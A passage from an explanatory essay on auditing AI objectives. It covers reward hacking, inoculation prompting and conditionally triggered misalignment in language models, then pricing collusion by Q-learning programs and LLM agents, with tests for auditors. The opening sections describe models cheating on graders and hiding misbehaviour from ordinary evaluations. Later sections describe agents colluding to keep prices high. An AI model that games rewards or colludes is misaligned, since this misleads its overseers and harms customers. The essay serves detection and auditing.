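They also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this on questionnaires, in debates and when judging its own cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, however, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than all five ordinary runs, so an auditor who had interviewed the model beforehand would have predicted the wrong result. If the documents had made no difference, all four runs would have scored worse than all five ordinary runs by chance only once in 126 times.

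Inoculation prompting does not always work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) gives a simple account of why instructing a model to cheat during training can reduce how much it learns to cheat. On this account, training changes behaviour by the difference between what the model already does and what the reward favours. Suppose the reward favours cheating all the time. If a model cheats 10% of the time under an ordinary prompt, training with that prompt raises the rate by 90 percentage points. If an instruction to cheat has already raised the rate to 80%, training adds only 20 points. If that increase carries over fully to the ordinary prompt, the trained model will cheat there 30% of the time instead of 100%. This fits the paper's finding that instructions which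 produce more bad behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards.

Other prompts may still bring out the behaviour. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and evil. The trained models behaved well with no instruction, or with one to be helpful and honest. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the wider misbehaviour, and prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", also did so to some extent.

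Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured how much ordinary tests can miss this. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when they asked for each answer in a format that resembled the training code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

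In another version, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. Inoculation prompts had a similar effect, and sentences in the same form as those prompts could trigger misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. The rates were lower, but not zero, when the researchers trained a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning. These models learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward, so the exact figures may not apply to reward-trained systems.

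### Choosing the tests

An auditor can list everything that stayed the same throughout training, then test the system with those things changed. In CoinRun this was the coin's position, and in the apple game it was the presence of monsters. For the kettle program, the list would include the practice rival, the wholesale cost of €10 and the number of competitors. If the list has ten entries, changing them one at a time takes ten tests, while trying every combination of changed and unchanged entries takes 1,024. An auditor who can't run that many should at least change the things most likely to differ in the real market.

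Each test needs a comparison with a policy that ignores the intended goal, like the script that got 55.50% of the coins. For a pricing program, the comparison might be a rule that copies the rival's price or never changes its own. Removing the thing the system is supposed to respond to also helps, as Shah and colleagues did with the coin. If the company says its prices follow costs, the auditor can hide the cost figures from the program and see whether the prices change.

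Tests should vary conditions both within and beyond the range used in training. The apple game shows why a test should last longer than any training run, and the auditor should test the kettle program with costs higher and lower than any in its training. For language models, the auditor also needs prompts both like and unlike the training data, including some that mention a grader and some that give no hint of one. Qi and colleagues' model looked safe on the tests without a grader.

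Retraining with different random seeds shows how much the behaviour depends on chance. If a fifth of seeds produce a bad policy, there is about a 33% chance that none of five new runs will produce one, and an auditor needs 14 runs to get that chance below 5%. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that the goal is right. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behaviour across several seeds because every training run had the coin in the same place. Retraining also tests only the training method, so the auditor has to test the particular program being sold separately.

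Companies will add any failed test to the next round of training. This is often the right fix, and in CoinRun a little variation in training was enough. But the auditor should withhold some tests, as Gray Swan does, so that the company can't train on all of them. For pricing software, the withheld tests should include rivals the company has never seen, since a pricing program's behaviour can depend on the partner it trained with.

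## Testing whether a profit reward leads to collusion

The best-studied pricing programs whose behavior depends on their training partners come from a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which Q-learning programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. Other economists have since repeated and varied the experiment and argued about what it means. Most kept the same reward, each firm's own profit, so their results show how much prices depend on factors other than the reward.

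### The market and the learning rule

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both firms choose a price at the same moment from a list of 15, evenly spaced from about 1.43 to 1.97. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 follows a standard formula called logit demand:

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither. The 0.25 measures how different the products are. If it were smaller, more customers would switch to save a little money. Firm 1's reward is its profit, $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$.

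| Both firms charge | Customers per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive price) | 47.1% | 0.223 |
| 1.775 (typical learned price) | 41.6% | 0.322 |
| 1.925 (joint-monopoly price) | 36.5% | 0.337 |

The learned price is the average from a replication in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). The collusion index runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. For the learned price, it is (1.775 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues calculate the index from profits instead of prices and call it the *profit gain*. For the same row, the profit gain is higher, at about 0.87, because profits hardly change near the monopoly price.

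Each program observes both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 situations, so its table of long-run values has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price p in situation s, the program earns a reward r, finds itself in situation s′, and changes one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\Big]$$

The learning rate α, here 0.15, is the weight on new information, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Suppose both firms charged 1.775 yesterday and do so again today. The entry for that choice is 6.00, the highest in its row, and the day's profit is 0.322. The term in square brackets is then 0.322 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.022, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.022, or about 6.003. If nothing else changed, it would approach 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44, the discounted value of earning 0.322 forever.

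At first the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. In the main version, the chance of a random price falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The rest of the time, they charge the price with the highest value. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session when those highest-value choices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 sessions, the average profit gain was 85%.

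A pair of programs charging 1.473 and a pair charging 1.775 could have the same reward code, with no term for an agreement or retaliation, so an auditor can't tell from the code which pair is competing. If one firm cut its price from 1.775 to 1.60, its profit would rise from 0.322 to 0.353 for a single period, but the rival's response to the cut is stored in the rival program's table, not in its reward code.

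### Forcing one firm to undercut

High prices alone don't meet economists' definition of collusion. The programs might have failed to learn that undercutting would raise their profits. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took the pricing rules each pair had learned, forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both follow their rules again.

When a pair had settled on 1.78 and one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned a reward–punishment scheme, with a short price war as the punishment.

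Calvano and colleagues had other reasons for this reading. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering. The researchers argue that a system merely returning to its resting point would be unlikely to do this. Across different learning settings, pairs with harsher price wars also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.76.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) supports these findings, using a market simple enough that the learned strategies could be interpreted. Q-learning programs again learned to punish price cuts. The most successful programs used "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a choice that turned out well and changing one that turned out badly.

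### Forcing one firm to raise its price

De Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same result from a forced undercut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This gives the rival extra customers and nothing to punish, yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises trigger price wars. They also found programs that settled below the competitive price and penalised departures from it.

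De Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a collusive rule could respond to any departure from the usual prices, upwards or downwards. So they also asked whether prices needed such a rule to return to their high level. With learning off, yesterday's two prices determine today's, so each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation. They followed every path. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance.

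Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. To judge how surprising such a return is, de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers and repeated the forced price change. In 70% of these trials, prices still returned to their earlier level, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The return took about 14 periods with random tables and about 5 with trained ones. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but a return by itself is weak evidence of a strategy.

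The further fall after a small cut is also weaker evidence than it seems. A table can have very different entries for neighbouring situations, so prices can move erratically as they recover, for no strategic reason. Still, the rival's price fell after an undercut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. If the entries for unusual situations were arbitrary, many more rivals should have kept their price or raised it. Something in training makes low prices the usual response to unfamiliar situations, even if its effect isn't specific to undercutting.

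### New partners

A program that had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high should be able to use it with a new partner. De Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, with learning turned off. Across 2,000 random matches, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price of about 1.53. The index was similar, at 0.138, when the matched programs had learned the same price in their original pairs.

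Calvano and colleagues had put the programs in new pairings and let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again quickly, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. A new competitor or a software update could therefore bring prices down, but perhaps only until the programs adapt.

De Moraes and De Losso also tested the programs against a scripted rival that plays *grim trigger*. The rival charges a high price until the other firm undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. A program that had learned that undercutting leads to punishment should not undercut this rival. But 77% of the programs did so within four periods, and the high price never returned.

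### A deviation that pays

De Moraes and De Losso's most damaging result is that a firm could raise its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by following the best possible plan against its partner. They also confirmed that a firm loses money in 92% of pairs if it undercuts once and then returns to its old rule. The average gain in the first period was 0.035, against a discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards. The best plan doesn't require a return to the old rule, and dynamic programming can find it because the partner's table is frozen.

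Suppose the partner, following its table, responds to most undercuts with a low price. But if the firm charged 1.62 yesterday and the partner charged 1.78, the partner charges 1.78 again. Once in that situation, the firm could charge 1.62 forever and earn about 10% more than by matching the partner's price. The optimal plans exploit weaknesses like this, and usually more complicated ones. Neither program finds them, because by the end of training both almost never try anything new.

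Calvano and colleagues concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". In about half of their sessions, each program played a best response to the other at the prices they actually charged, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. De Moraes and De Losso think this calculation considered changing one price at a time and then following the old rule. If so, the two results are compatible. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8% over all 225 situations, including those the programs never reach. An improvement of that size, available in every period, could add up to well over 17.5%.

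Training length also explains some of the gap. De Moraes and De Losso stopped most runs after two million periods. When they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had, the average gain from the best plan was smaller, at 10.4%, but still far from zero. Five pairs is a small sample, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reaches a similar conclusion by retraining one program while its rival's strategy stays fixed. The retrained program learned to exploit the rival with a plan more complex than a single undercut.

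The evidence favours a more modest claim than the original one, namely that these programs' responses make a one-off undercut unprofitable, but not undercutting in general. Both sides agree that prices are high, and customers pay 1.775 whichever explanation is correct.

The reason prices stay high matters for choosing a remedy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts the explanation that threats of punishment sustain them, and proposes adding a penalty to the reward. It proves that a large enough penalty rules out high prices that depend on such threats, and its simulations show much less collusion. But the proof doesn't cover high prices that survive only because neither program tries a profitable deviation. Legal proposals that target reward–punishment schemes, such as Harrington's, could have the same gap.

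### The same formula with different prices

Calvano and colleagues also changed other parts of the experiment and kept each firm's reward equal to its own profit.

| Version | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main version | 85% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

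With a low discount factor, the profit gain falls to 16%, as economic theory predicts, and most of what remains is not a sign of collusion. The competitive price isn't among the 15 prices the programs can choose, and rounding it up to the next available price would alone give a profit gain of 12%. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, the profit gain was again only slightly above what rounding would produce. They count both results as evidence that the high prices in the main version come from real strategies.

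Contrary to the theory, the profit gain rises slightly again as the discount factor falls below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues believe this happens because the discount factor also affects how quickly new rewards replace old information in the table. So even a setting that appears to specify how much the firm values the future partly controls how fast the algorithm learns.

The price list is an even less obvious influence. De Moraes and De Losso kept the range of prices the same, divided it more finely, and trained 1,024 pairs at each level:

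| Number of prices | Collusion index | Table entries | Periods of training per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 | 3,375 | 593 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 125,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 |

The last column is their two million training periods divided by the number of entries. With 200 prices, most entries can't have changed even once, so the low index probably reflects unfinished learning as well as weaker coordination. Calvano and colleagues trained until behaviour was stable, which may be why they found more collusion with 100 prices. Their profit gain of 70% corresponds to a collusion index of roughly 0.5 if both firms charge the same price. An authority that ordered a company to use a finer price list might therefore only delay collusion.

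Most of these experiments also give both firms the same software and settings. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, let the settings differ between programs and found that it was much harder for the programs to reach an outcome in which every firm earned more than the competitive profit. They could restore high prices by giving the programs a second objective, which an auditor could see by inspecting the reward.

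Results for more advanced software are mixed. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues trained neural networks with a profit reward in markets of three and five firms. Average prices ended up above the monopoly price. They stayed high even when each program could see only its own price and so could not detect a rival undercutting it. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), however, cites work in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding.

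### Why short-sighted programs can also charge high prices

A future price war can't deter a program with γ = 0 and no memory, and such a program can't punish a rival. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that these programs can still charge very high prices. In their market, each unit costs 2, the monopoly price is 10, and every customer buys from the cheaper firm. The firms share the customers if their prices are equal. They choose from 100 possible prices, of which 2.03 and 2.13 are the competitive ones.

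They compared two ways of learning from the same profit reward. One program changes only the entry for the price it charged. The other also works out what it would have earned at every other price, given what its rival charged, and changes all 100 entries. In 100 simulations of each:

| Entries changed each period | Lowest final price | Median final price |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 5.06 | 8.34 |
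| All prices | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The first kind of program gets stuck because of old information. All entries start between 10 and 20, more than any price can earn, so that the program tries every price and finds that each earns less than its entry. If it tries 8.79 while the rival charges less, it sells nothing, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the entry shrinks by a tenth each time. Eleven such periods lower an entry from 10 to 3.1.

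Later, both firms happen to charge 8.89. They split the customers and each earn (8.89 − 2)/2, or about 3.45. Undercutting to 8.79 would now win every customer and earn 6.79, nearly twice as much. But the entry for 8.79 is still 3.1, below 3.45, so the program doesn't try it. If every other entry is also below 3.45 for both firms, they will charge 8.89 forever.

The second kind of program would calculate that a price of 8.79 could have earned 6.79 today. A single update raises its entry for that price from 3.1 to 3.5, and in the next period the program undercuts its rival. The rival then does the same, and prices fall to the competitive level after about 105 periods.

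Asker, Fershtman and Pakes proved that this holds more generally in a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023). When short-sighted programs correctly update their estimates for all prices, they can settle only at competitive prices. If they update only the estimate for the price they charged, they might settle at any price on the list, depending on the starting values. Banchio and Mantegazza offer a related theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). When programs are slow to learn how much the competitive action would earn, their estimates become linked, and both estimate that high prices would earn more.

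Updating every entry exactly requires the demand formula and the rival's price, and real firms rarely know the demand formula. A rougher method, which assumes only that customers buy less when the price rises, also helped a great deal. After a day without sales at 8.79, for example, a program using this method can infer that 9.50 would have sold nothing either. Final prices with this method ranged from 2.03 to 3.84.

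Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) responded in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that these programs explore in an unusual way, because their high starting values make them try prices mechanically, whereas the programs in the 2020 experiment tried prices at random. They maintain that with random exploration, programs that update only the price charged learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), accepts that "spurious" collusion exists, meaning high prices in markets where real collusion is impossible or can't be an equilibrium.

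The reply only partly succeeds. Asker and colleagues added random exploration for 10,000 periods, which lowered prices but did not make them competitive. The median final price was 8.03 with the least exploration and 4.15 with the most. Adding competitors lowered prices more, to a median of 2.03 with five firms, even without random exploration.

When programs also count future profits, updating every entry lowers prices but doesn't make them competitive. With γ = 0.95 and a memory of yesterday's prices, the median price was 6.25 for programs that updated the entries for all prices and 10 for those that updated only one, while the highest competitive price was 2.52. A program can calculate what another price would have earned today, but not how its rival would have responded tomorrow, so its estimates of longer-term consequences can remain wrong. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) also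 cites other researchers' finding that updating every action made bidding less competitive in a simulated auction with three unequal bidders.

For an auditor, the update rule, the starting values and the exploration schedule therefore matter at least as much as the reward.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), covers German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2016. The stations didn't disclose this, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted the software. According to Schlechtinger and colleagues, the researchers saw no effect at first and then a gradual move to higher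 prices, and inferred from this that the software had learned to collude tacitly.

The comparison with isolated stations is useful because better demand forecasts should also help a station without competitors. The delay is also consistent with learning. But Grondin and colleagues object that firms may have introduced better pricing models at the same time as learning software, and the data can't separate the two. A fixed rule that matches any price cut can also keep prices high without learning. The researchers saw the prices but not the code, so they couldn't check what the software was optimising or whether it learned.

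Slow learning also makes it harder to use the simulations to explain the stations' behavior. With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to learn, which would take more than 230 years at a station that changes its price ten times a day. If the petrol software did learn to collude, it must have used a much faster method or trained in a simulator first, though the re-pairing results suggest that coordination learned with one partner doesn't transfer well to another. The petrol study is good evidence that pricing software can raise margins when competitors all use it, but much weaker evidence of how it does so.

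### Tests on a frozen pricing program

An authority with access to the software can test for collusion much better than one with only price data. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts demand suspects' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. De Moraes and De Losso argue that most of their tests would also work on neural networks. The tests below all start with learning switched off.

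1. Pair the program with strangers. Use copies from other training runs and, if possible, other companies' software. If prices stay high, the program has a strategy that works beyond its original partner. If they collapse, the high prices depended on the pair.
2. Force prices up as well as down, by several amounts and for more than one period. A rival that responds only to undercutting is much better evidence of punishment than one that responds to everything.
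3. Start from many different past prices and record where the program ends up. Repeat this with randomly filled tables, to see how often prices would return by chance.
4. Use scripted rivals, including one that never reacts and one that plays grim trigger. The test has to begin at the high price. From a random starting point, the grim-trigger rival will often treat the first price as an undercut and charge the competitive price from then on, which makes it identical to a rival that always does so.
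5. Look for the most profitable response to the program. For a small table, dynamic programming gives the exact answer. For a neural network or a language model that sets prices, the auditor can train a new program against the frozen one, as in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*. A large gain means that the program doesn't deter a capable rival, though its prices may still be high.
6. Hide the rival's past prices and see whether the program's own prices change. A program that ignores them isn't necessarily competing, since *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* warns that programs can learn reward–punishment schemes that a check of their inputs would miss.

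If the program will keep learning after installation, the auditor should then switch learning back on in the new pairs and count the periods until prices rise again. A recovery of 20,000 periods would take 55 years if the program changed its price once a day, but only two weeks if it did so every minute.

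## Auditing objectives written in words

A firm can skip that training by having a language model set its prices. The model's developer has already trained it, first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and neither stage involved this firm's profits. The firm states its objective in a prompt. The model's parameters don't change while it sets prices, so it adapts to the market only through new prompts, which also include recent prices and sales and often the model's earlier notes.

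An auditor of such a system cannot request its pricing reward, because there isn't one. The firm's objective may be a single sentence, without weights or a discount factor.

### Two prompts that ask for profit

The best-known experiment is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last updated August 2026). They first gave five language models a market with no competitor. Only GPT-4 found the best price, so they used it for both firms in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, where each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.925.

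In each period, each firm's copy of GPT-4 received its instructions, the unit cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of past results and its own notes from the previous period. It did not receive the demand formula, and nobody told it that its rival was a computer. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made it the top priority to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", and both encouraged the model to explore different strategies. They differed in the next few lines:

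- The **profit prompt** added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The **volume prompt** allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

They ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 periods each, and averaged the last 50. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price under the volume prompt was 1.689, a collusion index of about 0.48. Prices under the profit prompt were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

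The fact about demand in the volume prompt does not explain the difference. When the researchers asked fresh copies of the model whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, all 20 with each prompt answered yes. The model therefore had the same information under both prompts, which differed in emphasis.

Neither prompt mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars, and a law-abiding shop could have written either. An auditor looking for suspicious words would probably stop at "aggressive", which is in the prompt that led to *lower* prices. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, found a similar pattern when two Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. The agents took five rounds to specialise partially when given a prompt about dominating the competition, but had split the market completely after two rounds when given a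 neutral prompt about efficiency. This evidence is weak because each prompt had only ten rounds.

Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

### Whether concern about price wars raises prices

To find out why the prompts led to different prices, Fish and colleagues studied the plans GPT-4 wrote for its next period. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from the profit prompt.

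The researchers tested whether the plans affected the prices or were only correlated with them, using a method they call *implantation*. They returned a finished run to an early period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and had it set that period's price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting made it 0.038 lower. They deleted the other notes in both cases, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

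This is good evidence that concern about price wars contributes to the high prices, but not that this concern explains most of them, since even the volume prompt led to prices more than 0.2 above the competitive level. The effect might build up over many periods, but the trials measured only one period.

Fish and colleagues also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's last price. A rival's cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut in the next period of about 0.01 under the profit prompt and about 0.002 under the volume prompt. They consider this consistent with a reward–punishment scheme. But their regression treats price rises and cuts alike, so it can't distinguish punishment from a general habit of following the rival. De Moraes and De Losso found the same problem with Q-learning programs.

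In another test, Fish and colleagues replaced the missing discount factor with words, rewriting the volume prompt to state that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price over 12 runs was almost unchanged at 1.685, but the plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, led the model to consider it more.

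### Other models, other prices

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 and again found supracompetitive prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, wrote their own prompt, which gave the discount factor as a number (0.95), and tried it on a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. All these results are for two identical agents in the same market:

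| Model | Prompt | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Volume | 1.689 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | Profit | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit | 1.730 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Volume | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Keppo and colleagues' | 1.801 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | Keppo and colleagues' | 2.312 | 1.86 |

The profit prompt led to higher prices than the volume prompt in the two models tested with both. But the volume prompt led to prices well above the competitive level with GPT-4 and below it with DeepSeek-V3.1, so an auditor can certify a prompt only for a specific model. GPT-5-mini's price was so far above the monopoly price that both firms would have earned more by charging less.

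Keppo and colleagues' agents responded to an explicit discount factor of 0, which means that a firm cares only about today's profit. Such a firm should charge about 1.47, the competitive price. The DeepSeek pair charged 1.472, but the GPT-5-mini pair charged 1.046, barely above cost. A number in a prompt is only text to the model, and different models respond to it differently.

The newest models in these experiments are Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In one run, two GPT-5.6 Terra agents charged the monopoly price in almost every period. In another run, with more reasoning switched on, the market price was still close to that level. Stronger models have come out since. These results don't show how those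 models would price, but nothing so far suggests that the problem disappears as models improve.

### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion between language models is fragile because real competitors differ from one another. They ran each combination of agents ten times with the DeepSeek model, for up to 1,000 periods. Two identical, patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent had a discount factor of 0, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning program, the markup was 2% if the program was frozen and 8% if it was still learning. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

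They also report that adding sellers eventually breaks up collusion. This is less clear than it seems, because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for *two* sellers. In the same demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers enter:

| Sellers | Price charged | Reported excess over 1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Excess over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
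| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

With three sellers, the agents charged the full monopoly price. With five, prices never met the researchers' test for convergence, and 1.514 is the average of the lowest price in each run's last period. Five sellers were much worse than three at keeping prices high, but customers still paid well above the competitive price.

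Other experiments also had mixed results. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that GPT-5 and the other proprietary models they tested kept prices above the competitive level with three sellers as well as two. They also warn that reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three identical agents repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again, while four settled at the monopoly price.

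Diversity among agents has limits too. With GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience lowered the excess from 57% to 36% and differences in data lowered it to 42%, both still far above what the identical DeepSeek agents charged. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied a different kind of market and found that sellers running on a mixture of models were not always less prone to collude than sellers sharing one.

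Sharing a model creates a risk of its own. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes two sellers who delegate their prices to the same model. The model has some leaning towards high prices, and its *output fidelity* is how closely its recommendations follow that leaning. The developer periodically retrains the model, which changes the leaning. Cao and Hu prove that the market always ends up at competitive prices if fidelity is below a critical level, but that high prices can also last if fidelity is above it, depending on the model's initial leaning.

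Firms raise fidelity when they configure a model to give consistent, reproducible answers, which auditors would also like. An auditor who examined each seller's prompt separately could find nothing wrong with either and miss that both prices came from one model. This theoretical result about two sellers doesn't show how close any real model is to the threshold.

### The British authority's advice

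Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) responded to this research in *AI and collusion*, a blog post of 4 March 2026, which warns that a traditional audit of an algorithm might not be enough. It suggests that firms using language models consider "linguistic stress testing prompts, and including explicit anti-collusion constraints". Jain and Kiran had proposed "linguistic stress tests", simulations with many different wordings of a prompt, three months earlier. The CMA doesn't specify how to carry out the test, what result would count as a failure or how to word the constraints.

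Written constraints lowered prices in two studies, but by very different amounts. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.312 to 1.044. At that price, which is close to cost, each firm would earn only about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a business would have a strong reason to remove the instruction. Garra warned DeepSeek-V3.1 that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Under the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.730 to 1.582, and six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive price.

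Garra got closer to the competitive price by changing the profits reported to the agents. Whenever prices stayed high, a simulated regulator subtracted expected damages from those profits, without telling the agents the formula. The average price fell to 1.508. However, seven runs per version is a small sample, and Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the best intervention depends on the model.

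### How a stress test could work

Suppose the kettle shop's prompt is "set prices to maximise long-run profit". The auditor writes 20 versions that a manager would consider equivalent. Some use synonyms or change the order, some add a reminder about margins or sales, and one might be a translation. The model, the price history and everything else stay the same.

Each version then sets prices in a simulated market against a copy of itself. The test repeats this several times because a language model's answers are partly random. With two sellers and 20 runs of 300 periods for each version, the test takes 240,000 calls to the model. This is affordable with a cheap model, since Garra's experiments cost roughly $100 in total.

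The auditor also needs a benchmark and a threshold, which might be a collusion index of 0.2. The benchmark is the competitive price for the simulated costs, demand and number of sellers, and the five-seller result above shows how misleading the wrong benchmark can be. If prices in Calvano and colleagues' market varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average index over 20 runs would have a margin of error of about 0.15. A version that scored 0.4 would clearly fail, while one that scored 0.3 would need more runs.

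Testing many versions also produces false alarms. If each of 20 harmless versions has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one will fail about 64% of the time. The auditor should repeat any failed version with fresh runs before drawing a conclusion. A wide spread between versions also makes a pass less reassuring. If the index ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across wordings with no discernible difference in meaning, a minor edit to the shop's own wording could turn its pass into a failure.

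Finally, the auditor repeats the test with the anti-collusion constraint added, to check that it works with this model and these wordings.

### What the test would miss

The price also depends on settings other than the prompt's wording. Bichler and colleagues first gave two Gemini 3 Flash agents a profit prompt like Fish and colleagues' and the full price history, and had them make a new decision every period. In Calvano and colleagues' market, these agents charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the collusion index, and so did replacing the history with a summary. When the researchers did both and also had the model choose a spread of prices once every 50 periods, the index fell to 0.13. Depending on these settings, the same model and prompt could have passed or failed a stress test that varied only the prompt.

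Hiding a rival's prices is not a reliable remedy, however. In one run in the winner-takes-all market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices worked out from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The average market price was 0.26, compared with a cost of 0.10 and a monopoly price of 0.36.

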